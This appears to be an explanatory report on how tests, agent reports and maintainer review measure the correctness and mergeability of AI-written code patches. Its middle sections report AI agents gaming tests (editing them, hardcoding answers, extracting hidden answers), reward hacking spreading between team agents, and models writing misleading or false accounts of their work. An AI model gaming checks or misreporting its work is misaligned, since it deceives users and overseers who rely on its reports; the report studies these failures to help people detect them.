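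In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model write subtly wrong versions of each reference solution that still passed the original tests, and then write new tests to reject those versions. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, while UTBoost's extra tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. Twenty-five of the rejected patches sent a database password to another program without first converting it to text, which fails if the password is a number. The original test missed this error because it tried only the password "secret".

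SWE-ABS checked the new tests for all 500 tasks before settling on the 19.8% figure. It corrected the tests for 53 tasks because they required details specific to the reference solution. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the figure to 15.2%.

| Method | Passing patches | Share judged wrong | How a patch was found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's extra tests | 11,041 | 1% | It failed an added test |
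| TestJack | 805 | 7.6% | It failed a new test that an AI agent judged fair |
| PatchDiff and all project tests | 877 | 11% (estimate) | It failed a project test, or people judged a difference to be a fault |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 19.8% | It failed an added test, after people had corrected unfair ones |

TestJack's patches also came only from GPT-5.6, which is newer than the agents in the other studies and probably made fewer mistakes for the tests to miss. For small Python fixes like these, a reasonable working estimate is that one in ten passing patches is wrong, though the true rate could be twice that. Much higher figures need careful interpretation. Yao, Wang and colleagues note that an early manual audit called SWE-Bench+ cut one agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. But the audit removed patches whose solutions had leaked to the agent as well as those that passed weak tests.

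### Reading a claim that the tests pass

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* proposes recording five things about any claim that a patch is correct: where the tests came from, what they cover, what determines the right answer, whether the tests ran properly, and how people settled doubtful cases. Strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another.

One SWE-Bench Pro task in the TestJack audit was to make Navidrome, a music server, remember the image files that belong to each album. The request called for a new database column to hold them. GPT-5.6 wrote code to find the images and a field to store them in, but its patch passed its tests even though it never created the column.

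The project's developers wrote the test and the agent had not seen it, so it is better evidence than a test the agent used while writing the patch. Even a hidden test is no longer independent if the agent learns whether the patch passed and revises it accordingly.

The benchmark tested too little of the patch. Its one test checked that scanning a folder finds a file called `cover.jpg`. That test ran 6.7% of the lines the patch added and checked one of six required behaviours. Line coverage can also overstate how much a test checks, because a test may run a line without checking its result.

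The expected result was written down and correct, but this isn't always so. If a tool generates tests by recording what a faulty program currently does, those tests may reject a patch that fixes the fault.

The test also ran properly, as far as anyone can tell. On other projects, a "pass" may include skipped tests or come from a log that the scoring program misread. In one of the old program-repair experiments, the patched PHP interpreter helped to run the tests used to judge whether it worked.

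The Navidrome case left little doubt, but people often disagree about whether a patch is correct. In a study that the same report describes, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on only 118. Sorting every patch into right or wrong therefore probably hides some disagreement.

The Navidrome pass was respectable in most ways, but it was almost no evidence of whether the feature worked. The project's older database tests, already in the repository, were better evidence. They fail on this patch with the error "no such column: image_files", but the benchmark didn't run them.

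## Can an agent's own tests and reports count as evidence?

A coding agent usually returns its patch with new tests, a log of the commands it ran, and a summary that ends with something like "all tests pass". Even the faulty Django guard came with a test the agent wrote for it. These tests and reports can be useful, but they come from the same agent as the patch, so they may contain the same mistakes.

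### Tests written by the author of the patch

Suppose a shop wants its till to round prices to the nearest five cents, and an agent takes this to mean rounding up. The agent writes code that turns $1.01 into $1.05 and a test that expects $1.05. The test passes even though the correct result is $1.00, because the agent based both the code and the test's expected result on the same misreading.

The agent's tests are much better at catching slips, such as a mistyped variable name or a crash when the price is zero, than misreadings of the request. Suppose that, of 100 patches, ten are wrong because of slips and ten because of misreadings. If the agents' own tests reject nine of the slips, none of the misreadings and no good patches, 91 patches remain, of which 80 (88%) are right. More tests of the same kind might catch the last slip and raise the figure to 89%, but no higher. One test by somebody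 who has read the request afresh could then be more useful than another hundred from the agent, because it could catch a misreading.

Some agent-written tests don't even catch simple mistakes. If an agent runs its new code and copies the output into the test as the expected result, the test will pass whether or not the output is correct.

### Does the test fail on the old code?

The simplest remedy is to run each new test on the unpatched program. As in SWE-bench, a test is evidence of new behaviour only if it fails without the patch and passes with it.

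An agent's test also has to fail on the old code for the right reason. A Django test that supplies the word "yes" and expects an error should fail because no error appears. But if the test starts by importing a function that the patch introduced, it will fail because the function is missing, even if the rest of the test checks nothing. Somebody has to read the failure message to tell the difference. Adding an empty version of the missing function to the old code and rerunning the test will usually show whether the rest of the test detects the bug.

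This rule takes little effort to apply and removes many worthless tests, but it doesn't catch misreadings. The shop's old code leaves $1.01 unchanged, so the test that expects $1.05 fails there, apparently for the right reason, and then passes on the patch. The rule also can't reveal cases that nobody tested. The "yes" test satisfies the rule even though Django still accepts the number 1.

The rule applies only to tests of new behaviour. A test that guards against regressions should pass on both versions, and so should most tests of a patch that only tidies the code or makes it faster.

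### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also make a test pass without doing what the user asked, as one did in the TestJack audit when it cut the end off its compressed data. Researchers call this test gaming or reward hacking. It is hard to measure because a gamed test and an honest mistake can look alike.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by making the tests contradict the request, so an agent can pass only by violating the request. It uses tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. In some tasks it changes one expected value, and in others it adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. The instructions tell agents to stop and explain if they find a faulty test.

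GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, but only 2.9% of the short problems. Some models mostly edited the tests, even though the instructions forbade it. Others often left the tests unchanged and wrote code that returned the required answer only for the tested input.

An agent that can solve a task honestly has less to gain from gaming it, so the 76% is not a rate for ordinary work. But OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro that unfair tests are fairly common, and a pass on one should raise some suspicion.

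The agents' instructions and permissions greatly affected how often they gamed the tests. On the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 gamed 66% under looser instructions and 54% under strict ones. When Zhong and colleagues also let it end the task by asking for human help, the rate fell to 9%. The same option cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12% but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated gaming, though agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but other kinds of gaming continued.

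Strict instructions don't always prevent cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a research task on which o3 planned to game the scoring in most runs, even after METR told it not to cheat. Misunderstanding the user can't explain all of this behavior. In another case, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

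Gaming rates varied widely between tasks. METR detected gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of software tasks, but in every run of one AI research task. METR suggests that o3 may have gamed the research tasks more because it could see the whole scoring program. The 0.7% figure may be too low. When METR compared two detection methods on an older model's runs, each missed cases that the other found.

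Newer models still cheat. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of what the model can do.

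### Cheating that spreads

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents short problems from ImpossibleBench, whose tests each contained one wrong expected value, and forbade them to get around the tests. The agents that worked alone all ran GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of them cheated anyway. Other agents worked in teams and shared a file of their teammates' code, which the system labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

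Part of that gap may arise because problems that make cheating more likely also make a team more likely to have a cheat in its file. Vaid removed this difficulty in a later experiment by choosing what the file contained. When the file held no cheat, 44% of the agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, as did 17% of those running GPT-5.6 Terra and 9% of those running GPT-4.1. Adding one accepted cheat raised these shares to 96%, 58% and 86% respectively. The 44% rate may be due to another sentence these agents had read, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence alone was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat.

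Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted. That is an excellent result, but the problems were short, and GPT-5 had also cheated far less on short problems than in large repositories.

A rejected cheat could still lead other agents on the team to cheat. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the file cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. When the cheat had no label, a warning cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

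Agreement among agents on a team can be weak evidence that their code works. If ten agents all report that their patches pass, nine may have taken the idea of cheating from the first. Comparing their code may not reveal this, because every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote original code.

### How accurate are agents' reports?

An agent's report can mislead without containing a false sentence. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment at Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each tried to invent a better way to train AI models. Both struggled, so they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their results. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but Fable 5's mentioned the repeated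 runs only in passing and Sol's left them out, although readers needed this information to judge the results.

Other reports are false. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. It had done neither, and the supporting script just set the result to the known answer. In some tests where tools were unavailable, the model's written reasoning included a plan to disclose the problem, but its final answer presented unverified work as complete.

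Such failures may be getting rarer. When OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations with Sol and GPT-5.5, Sol misrepresented finished work about 30% less often. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 wrote dishonest code summaries in 4.6% of cases, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026). Even at 4.6%, a team that accepts 50 patches a week would read about two dishonest summaries in that time, if its work resembled the tests.

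Agents often finish without checking their final code. Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 real working sessions with a coding agent. The sessions contained 893 episodes of code editing, each running from one human message to the next. They estimate that 23.4% of these episodes ended without any check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). A test run before the last edit is evidence only about an earlier version of the code. Of the 322 to-do items that the agent marked as completed after an edit, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark.

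All the sessions came from one developer using one product, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere. The rates also don't measure false reports, because an agent may finish without claiming to have checked anything. Khan and Kumar recorded only whether a check ran, so an episode that ended with a failed test counts as verified. On the other hand, they couldn't see checks the developer made outside the agent.

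When the agent did check its work, it mostly ran the changed program or looked at it in a browser. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks. Running a program is a sensible way to find out whether it works, but it may leave nothing another person can repeat.

Human programmers' reports often lack measurements too. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, all meant to make software faster or less wasteful. The agents gave some evidence that the change worked in 82.3% of their pull requests, and the people did in 80.6%. In both groups, only about 42% of all pull requests included a measurement to support the claim.

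The groups differed more in the kind of evidence they gave. Agents used benchmarks less often than people did (46.1% against 57.2%) and relied more on reasoning from the code that it should run faster, though the gap in benchmark use had closed by the end of the study in June 2026. Such reasoning can be correct, but a change that saves work in one place may use more memory or time in another, and Peng and colleagues found that neither group regularly measured these effects.

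### Turning a report into evidence

An agent's report is most useful when someone else can use it to rerun the checks. Instead of just "thoroughly tested", it should give the exact version of the code, the command, the input and the result, so that a reviewer or a server can repeat the check in a few minutes. A claim that a function is 40% faster should come with the benchmark script and the data. If the result can vary between runs, the report should also include how many times the agent ran the check.

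A repeat of the agent's test run should use a fresh copy of the final patch, with the project's original tests restored in case the agent changed them. It should also include the agent's new tests, run on both the old and the new code. If the results match the agent's report, the reviewer knows that the report was accurate and that these tests pass on the new code. The reviewer still has to judge whether the tests check enough.

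Logs can help a reviewer find the right commands, but a log of requested edits can list changes that aren't in the code. In Khan and Kumar's sessions, 1.1% of the edits the agent requested never succeeded. In 16 of the 45 sessions, the raw logs also contained text that looked like passwords or access keys. Developers should remove such text before attaching a log to a public pull request.

A problem that an agent reports is usually worth investigating. If the agent writes that a test contradicts the request, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, a person can compare the two and correct whichever is wrong.

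The agent's summary is also good evidence of how it understood the request. If the agent writes that the till now "rounds prices up to the next five cents", the shop's owner can spot the mistake immediately, even though all the agent's own tests passed.

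## Would maintainers accept the changes?

A maintainer may refuse to merge a patch that does what the user asked and passes every test. The patch may, for example, repeat code the project already has, or take 60 lines to do what could be done in ten. Such objections are reasonable because maintainers have to read and repair the code long after the agent has finished. A patch is "mergeable" if a maintainer would accept it as it stands.

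Tests measure only part of what maintainers look for in a change. To measure the rest, METR had maintainers review agents' patches, and the software company Cognition had maintainers turn their standards into rules that a computer can apply.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers for its main study, published in March 2026. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models wrote for those tasks. The newest of the models was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

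Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and used the 31 failing patches to check this assumption. Those patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. The sample is small and not random, but it suggests that such errors had little effect on the results.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would. METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix, and didn't say whether a person or an AI had written it. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any refusal. METR helped the agents by deleting stray debugging files from the patches and by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because the agents had no instructions to write proper ones.

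### How often maintainers reject human patches

Code review is partly subjective, so a maintainer may reject a patch that the same project once accepted. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 32 of them (68%). Some press reports wrongly put the figure at 100%, possibly because all the human patches passed the automated tests.

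The maintainers rejected 32% of the patches that the projects had once merged, which is their false-alarm rate if we count all of those patches as good. Many of these rejections were probably close calls, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. They often seem to have objected to details.

METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted the human patches. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Test scores don't need this adjustment, because the human patches passed the tests every time.

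The adjustment is sensible but rough. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score for the model in the example could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its margins of error. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are in the projects' published code. In that case, the 68% is too high and the agents' adjusted scores are too low.

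### The gap between tests and maintainers

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. The standard error, which is roughly how much this gap would vary from one sample of patches to another, was 2.7 points. The gap is about nine times that size, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The five models' patches passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks. After the adjustment, maintainers would merge patches on about 32% of the tasks, which is only a little more than half of the patches that pass. The gap between the two rates is about 24 points with the adjustment and 34.9 points without it.

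METR found a gap in all three projects, but its size varied from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it's impossible to tell whether its gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided their patches between them, so the study also doesn't show how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch.

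The gap looks even larger when measured as a time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes when it meant that maintainers would accept the change. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, with a standard error of 5.5. A difference at least that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time if the two were really rising at the same rate. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the trend went the other way. METR calls the evidence for a growing gap weak, which seems right.

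### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't properly fix the problem, broke other code, or was poor-quality code. They used all three reasons, but how often they used each one varied by model.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't properly fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 had 60 passing patches in the study, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the number that maintainers would merge hardly rose because many of the additional patches were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models. Test scores rose clearly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 and very little from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the second improvement was more useful to maintainers.

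A smaller study that METR published in August 2025 found a similar problem. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. One task was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge.

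Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. One of the four didn't do its main job correctly, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The March 2026 study had its reviewers ignore inadequate tests, so an ordinary review might have been harsher.

A rejected patch can still save time. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make one of the four passing patches mergeable, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to complete the tasks. These estimates are rough and leave out the time needed to find the problems.

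### What the reviews leave open

Agents in the March study had one attempt and received no feedback. A human contributor who forgets a naming rule usually gets a comment from the maintainer, fixes the name and resubmits the patch. An agent could do the same, and many complaints about code quality would probably disappear after one round of feedback. For this reason, METR does not conclude that agents cannot write mergeable code.

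The reviewers also had no automatic checks, because METR couldn't keep the projects' usual tools running on old versions of the code. The effect on the results is unclear, because a maintainer who can't run the tests may miss a regression or reject a sound patch out of caution.

The study's most important limitation today is that its models are old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. The study shows that test scores can greatly overstate how much of an agent's work maintainers would accept, but the acceptance rate for a current model could be much higher.

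### Turning a maintainer's standards into rules

In June 2026 Cognition introduced FrontierCode, a benchmark that tries to score mergeability without a person reading each patch. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and also wrote the criteria for judging solutions (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

A blocking criterion is one that a maintainer would insist on before merging, such as correct behaviour or acceptable speed. Failing a non-blocking criterion, such as readability, would not necessarily stop a merge. A patch that meets every blocking criterion scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, even if the criteria it meets make up 95% of the total weight.

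The benchmark runs hidden tests, as SWE-bench does, and adds several other checks. One runs the agent's own tests on the old code and requires them to fail. This automates a precaution described earlier and has the same weaknesses.

Scope checks limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. An agent that upgrades a library while correcting a date format could fail these checks even if the upgrade is harmless. A language model assesses matters such as style by comparing the edits with a written criterion.

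Another method deals with tests that are too strict. If an agent solves the problem but names a function differently from the reference solution, a language model edits the tests to use the name the agent chose, then runs them. In a few cases it edits the program instead. This should prevent tests from rejecting correct solutions, as happened in SWE-bench Verified when the tests required a function called `get_annotation`. But the language model might also edit a test so that code with a real fault passes.

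Before using their criteria, the maintainers tested them by writing lazy or wrong solutions to see if any would pass, and correct but unusual ones to see if any would fail. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over older benchmarks, but they describe it as two different results. One is a reduction in false passes compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and the other is a reduction in all wrong verdicts, both false passes and false failures, compared with several benchmarks.

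### When is a fault serious enough to block a merge?

One task asks the agent to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` to a C++ program and use it for every warning. The function should print the word "warning:" and send the message to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the function, as in this simplified version:

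```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only and sent the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text. Lu and colleagues object that the second assumes `LOG_WARNING()` will always write to standard error. If the maintainers later send warnings to a file, only the first line of each message will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

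This is a fair comment, since the request said to use the function for every warning, which could reasonably mean the whole message. But the agent's reading is also understandable, because the function's apparent purpose is to add "warning:", which belongs only on the first line. Many maintainers would merge this patch and tidy it later, or ask for a correction that takes a minute. Because the criterion is blocking, the patch gets the same zero as one that prints no warnings.

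A low total score on FrontierCode can therefore mean either that an agent's code often doesn't work, or that it works but often violates one of a particular maintainer's firm preferences. A score of 40% doesn't show that 60% of the agent's patches are broken, though a team with its own firm preferences may still find the score useful.

### Following the scores

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in Cognition's results, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks (the "Main" set) and 13.4% on the 50 hardest ("Diamond"). The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives 29.3% for Claude Fable 5. It doesn't name the set, but it lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 13.4%, so the set must be Diamond.

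A month later, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 46.5% on the Main set of a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1, which was 12 points above the model's earlier score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run in this version scores zero if the agent unfairly looked up the solution on the internet. That rule can only lower a score, so something else must have caused the rise, such as changes to the tasks or the scaffold.

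Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version released in October. It draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Some of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the agent should find and fix both.

The requests deliberately omit such details. Cognition contrasts them with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose instructions include a warning about "cases such as 1 == True". The same problem arose in the Django patch. An agent that has read the warning is much less likely to make that mistake, but real users seldom know which warnings to give.

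| Model | First version, Main | Version 1.1, Main | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | 46.5% | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 44.2% | 17.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | – | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 50.9% | 32.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 49.1% |

Every model scored on both later versions did worse on 2.0, so a score is hard to interpret without its version number. On version 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, almost 17 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1. Comparing that 49.1% with the 50.9% that Claude Fable 5.1 got on version 1.1 would make the newer model look slightly worse.

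The 49.1% comes from Anthropic, which ran the model at high reasoning effort. A patch that fails a blocking criterion scores zero and no patch can score more than 100%, so the model must have met all the blocking criteria in at least 49.1% of its attempts. The true share is probably higher, because few patches are likely to meet every non-blocking criterion too.

Small score differences deserve little weight, even within one version. In November, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 47.3%, up from 45.5% in October. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over it is therefore 3.6 points using the October score or 1.8 points using the November score.

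### Who sets the exam?

Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains models to run it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens by reporting that SWE-2 scored within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode at a much lower price. Pan and colleagues say that the company has been refining its principles of good software engineering through both FrontierCode and the training of its models. A Cognition model could therefore have an advantage on FrontierCode without having seen any of its tasks, because the same people decided what good code looks like for both the benchmark and the training.

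The scores don't suggest that Cognition rigs the benchmark. Version 2.0 cut the score of Cognition's own SWE-2 by more than half, while Claude Opus 5.5 lost only nine points. Four weeks later, Cognition's next model, SWE-2.1, scored 41.3%, about 17 points higher than SWE-2. Cognition reports that the new model also improved on Terminal-Bench 4.1, from 24.2% to 50.0%, which makes the quick recovery less suspicious.

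A bigger difficulty is that Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private. This is a good way to prevent the contamination that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI had to read SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks to discover that about 30% of them were broken. Outsiders can't check FrontierCode this way, so they have to rely on Cognition's own quality control and the reputations of the maintainers who took part.

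### Half, or one in thirteen?

According to METR, maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, but Yao and colleagues' TestJack audit refuted only 7.6%. The two studies examined different models' patches and judged them by different standards, so their results don't contradict each other.

METR used models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, while all of TestJack's patches on this benchmark came from the newer GPT-5.6. If METR repeated its study with GPT-5.6, maintainers might well reject a smaller share of the patches.

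The difference in standards is probably more important. A maintainer can object to a patch because a function is too long or a variable has a confusing name, but TestJack needs a failing test to refute a patch, and no test fails for those reasons. TestJack would therefore accept the `LOG_WARNING()` patch that FrontierCode scored at zero. It also can't refute a patch for a fault that the reference solution shares, while a maintainer can still object to that fault.

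Earlier studies estimated that between 11% and 20% of older agents' passing patches were wrong. If that was also true of the patches in METR's study, faulty behaviour would account for less than half of the rejections, and most of the others would concern code quality. This estimate is rough because the earlier studies may have missed faults and the maintainers may have seen faults that weren't there.

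Maintainers also accept code with faults. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the version the project merged. Cognition says its checks often turned up unusual cases that the merged code handled badly, and in one project an AI agent found a security hole. So code that a maintainer has approved may still need an audit like TestJack.

If both rates applied to the same 100 passing patches, maintainers would accept 50 and TestJack would refute eight. The number of patches that maintainers accepted and TestJack did not refute would then be between 42, if maintainers accepted all eight refuted patches, and 50, if they rejected all eight. To find out where in that range the number falls, maintainers would have to review the same patches that TestJack audits.

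## What does human review catch, and how much can it handle?

The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed their tests, so reviewers who know the code can find many problems that tests miss. But these maintainers were reviewing for a study, while ordinary reviewers have other work to do and, increasingly, a long queue of patches.

### Reading a patch

A reviewer normally reads the request and the diff, opens some of the surrounding code and perhaps runs the program. Some faults are easy to see this way. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers a file with a function whose description said it converted Celsius to Fahrenheit, but whose code converted Celsius to Kelvin. The description and the code are both on the screen, so a careful reader will probably notice the contradiction.

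A missing case is harder to see because no line in the diff is wrong. The patch for Navidrome, the music server, never created the database column its feature needed. A reviewer had to know that the feature needed the column and check for it to notice the omission.

Sometimes the missing edit belongs in a file that the diff doesn't show. Suppose an agent changes a function so that it returns nothing when a customer doesn't exist, and corrects the three calls to it in the same file. A fourth call, in another file, will now crash. The agent didn't change that file, so the reviewer won't see the call without searching for it.

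One defence is to list the expected cases before opening the diff. For the Django request, the list might be `True`, `False`, a word, a number and an empty value. A reviewer with this list has a reason to check what happens to the number 1, while one who starts with the code may see the guard and not consider that case.

Tests can also draw reviewers' attention away from the code. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. This shift is reasonable if the project's developers wrote the tests, but riskier if the agent did.

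### What reviewers find

Code review does more than find bugs, even when people wrote the code. In a classification cited by Khojah and colleagues, most changes that resulted from review improved the code's structure or documentation, and only a minority affected what the program did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a paper titled *Code reviews do not find bugs* and draws on research at Microsoft to describe review as a way of spreading knowledge as well as finding defects.

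Spreading knowledge may matter more when an agent writes the code. A human author usually remembers why a change looks the way it does and can help fix it. If an agent wrote the patch and nobody read it closely, the team may have no one who understands it.

Nobody seems to have published a catch rate for people reviewing AI-written patches. The closest is an experiment by Khojah and colleagues, in which 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. The same passage had the label for some reviewers and not for others, so any difference in behaviour came from the label rather than the quality of the code.

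Reviewers spent longer looking at labelled passages, up to 60% longer for more complex code. They did not read these passages more thoroughly, judging by the length of their eye jumps (short jumps suggest close reading). The label came with highlighting and the supposed prompt, which may have attracted some of the extra attention.

The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not score who found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped reviewers find faults. An earlier study they cite found that people who looked longer at faulty code caught more bugs. In the interviews, 20 of the 32 reviewers reported judging labelled code by the same criteria as the rest. Fourteen used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background.

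### More code, longer waits

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied what happened to code review when companies adopted coding agents. They used data from Jellyfish, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, the data covered 300 million events, such as pull requests, and more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026.

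After agents arrived, companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests where reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and reviewers wrote 35% more comments on each pull request. The share of employees who reviewed code also rose by 14%.

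The amount of software companies completed did not rise significantly. Chen and Stratton measured it by how quickly companies finished "issues" and "epics", which many teams use to track tasks and larger features. The size and complexity of these issues and epics did not change either, so companies don't seem to have been finishing bigger features at the same rate.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They identified when each company adopted agents, then compared the change in its figures after that date with the change at other companies over the same period. If pull requests rose by 30% at a company that adopted agents and by 7% at similar companies that didn't, the researchers would attribute the difference of 23 percentage points to the agents. This removes the effect of anything that happens to all the companies alike, such as a holiday or a slow economy.

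It can't separate the effect of agents from that of something else that happens at one company just as the company adopts them. A firm that buys agents because it is starting a large new product would probably write more code, and review it more slowly, even without them. The latest months are also hard to judge because 95% of the companies had adopted agents by the end of the study, leaving few for comparison. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out a small increase in completed software.

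The longer wait doesn't fully explain why output stayed flat. A team can merge the same number of patches each week even if each takes ten days to merge instead of seven. The longer wait does lengthen the queue, because in a steady state the number of open pull requests equals the number arriving per day times the average number of days each stays open. With 23% more arriving and each staying open 49% longer, about 83% more would be open (1.23 × 1.49 = 1.83).

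If completed software stayed flat, the extra effort must have gone elsewhere. Reviewers may be spending time on review instead of building features, and authors may be spending it on corrections. The figures for reviewers and requested changes fit both explanations. But an earlier version of the study, with 500 companies, had already found no significant rise in completed features when Jellyfish was reporting that pull requests moved through faster. Slow review is therefore probably not the only reason.

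*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, also suggests that much of the extra code never becomes extra software. Successive generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits (saved sets of edits) by 180%, but the increase was only about 30% by the release stage.

It is less clear whether AI-written code needs more rounds of correction. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. A detailed study of one company by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds after accounting for the author, the month and the size of the change. AI-written pull requests there still took about 20% longer from first human review to merge.

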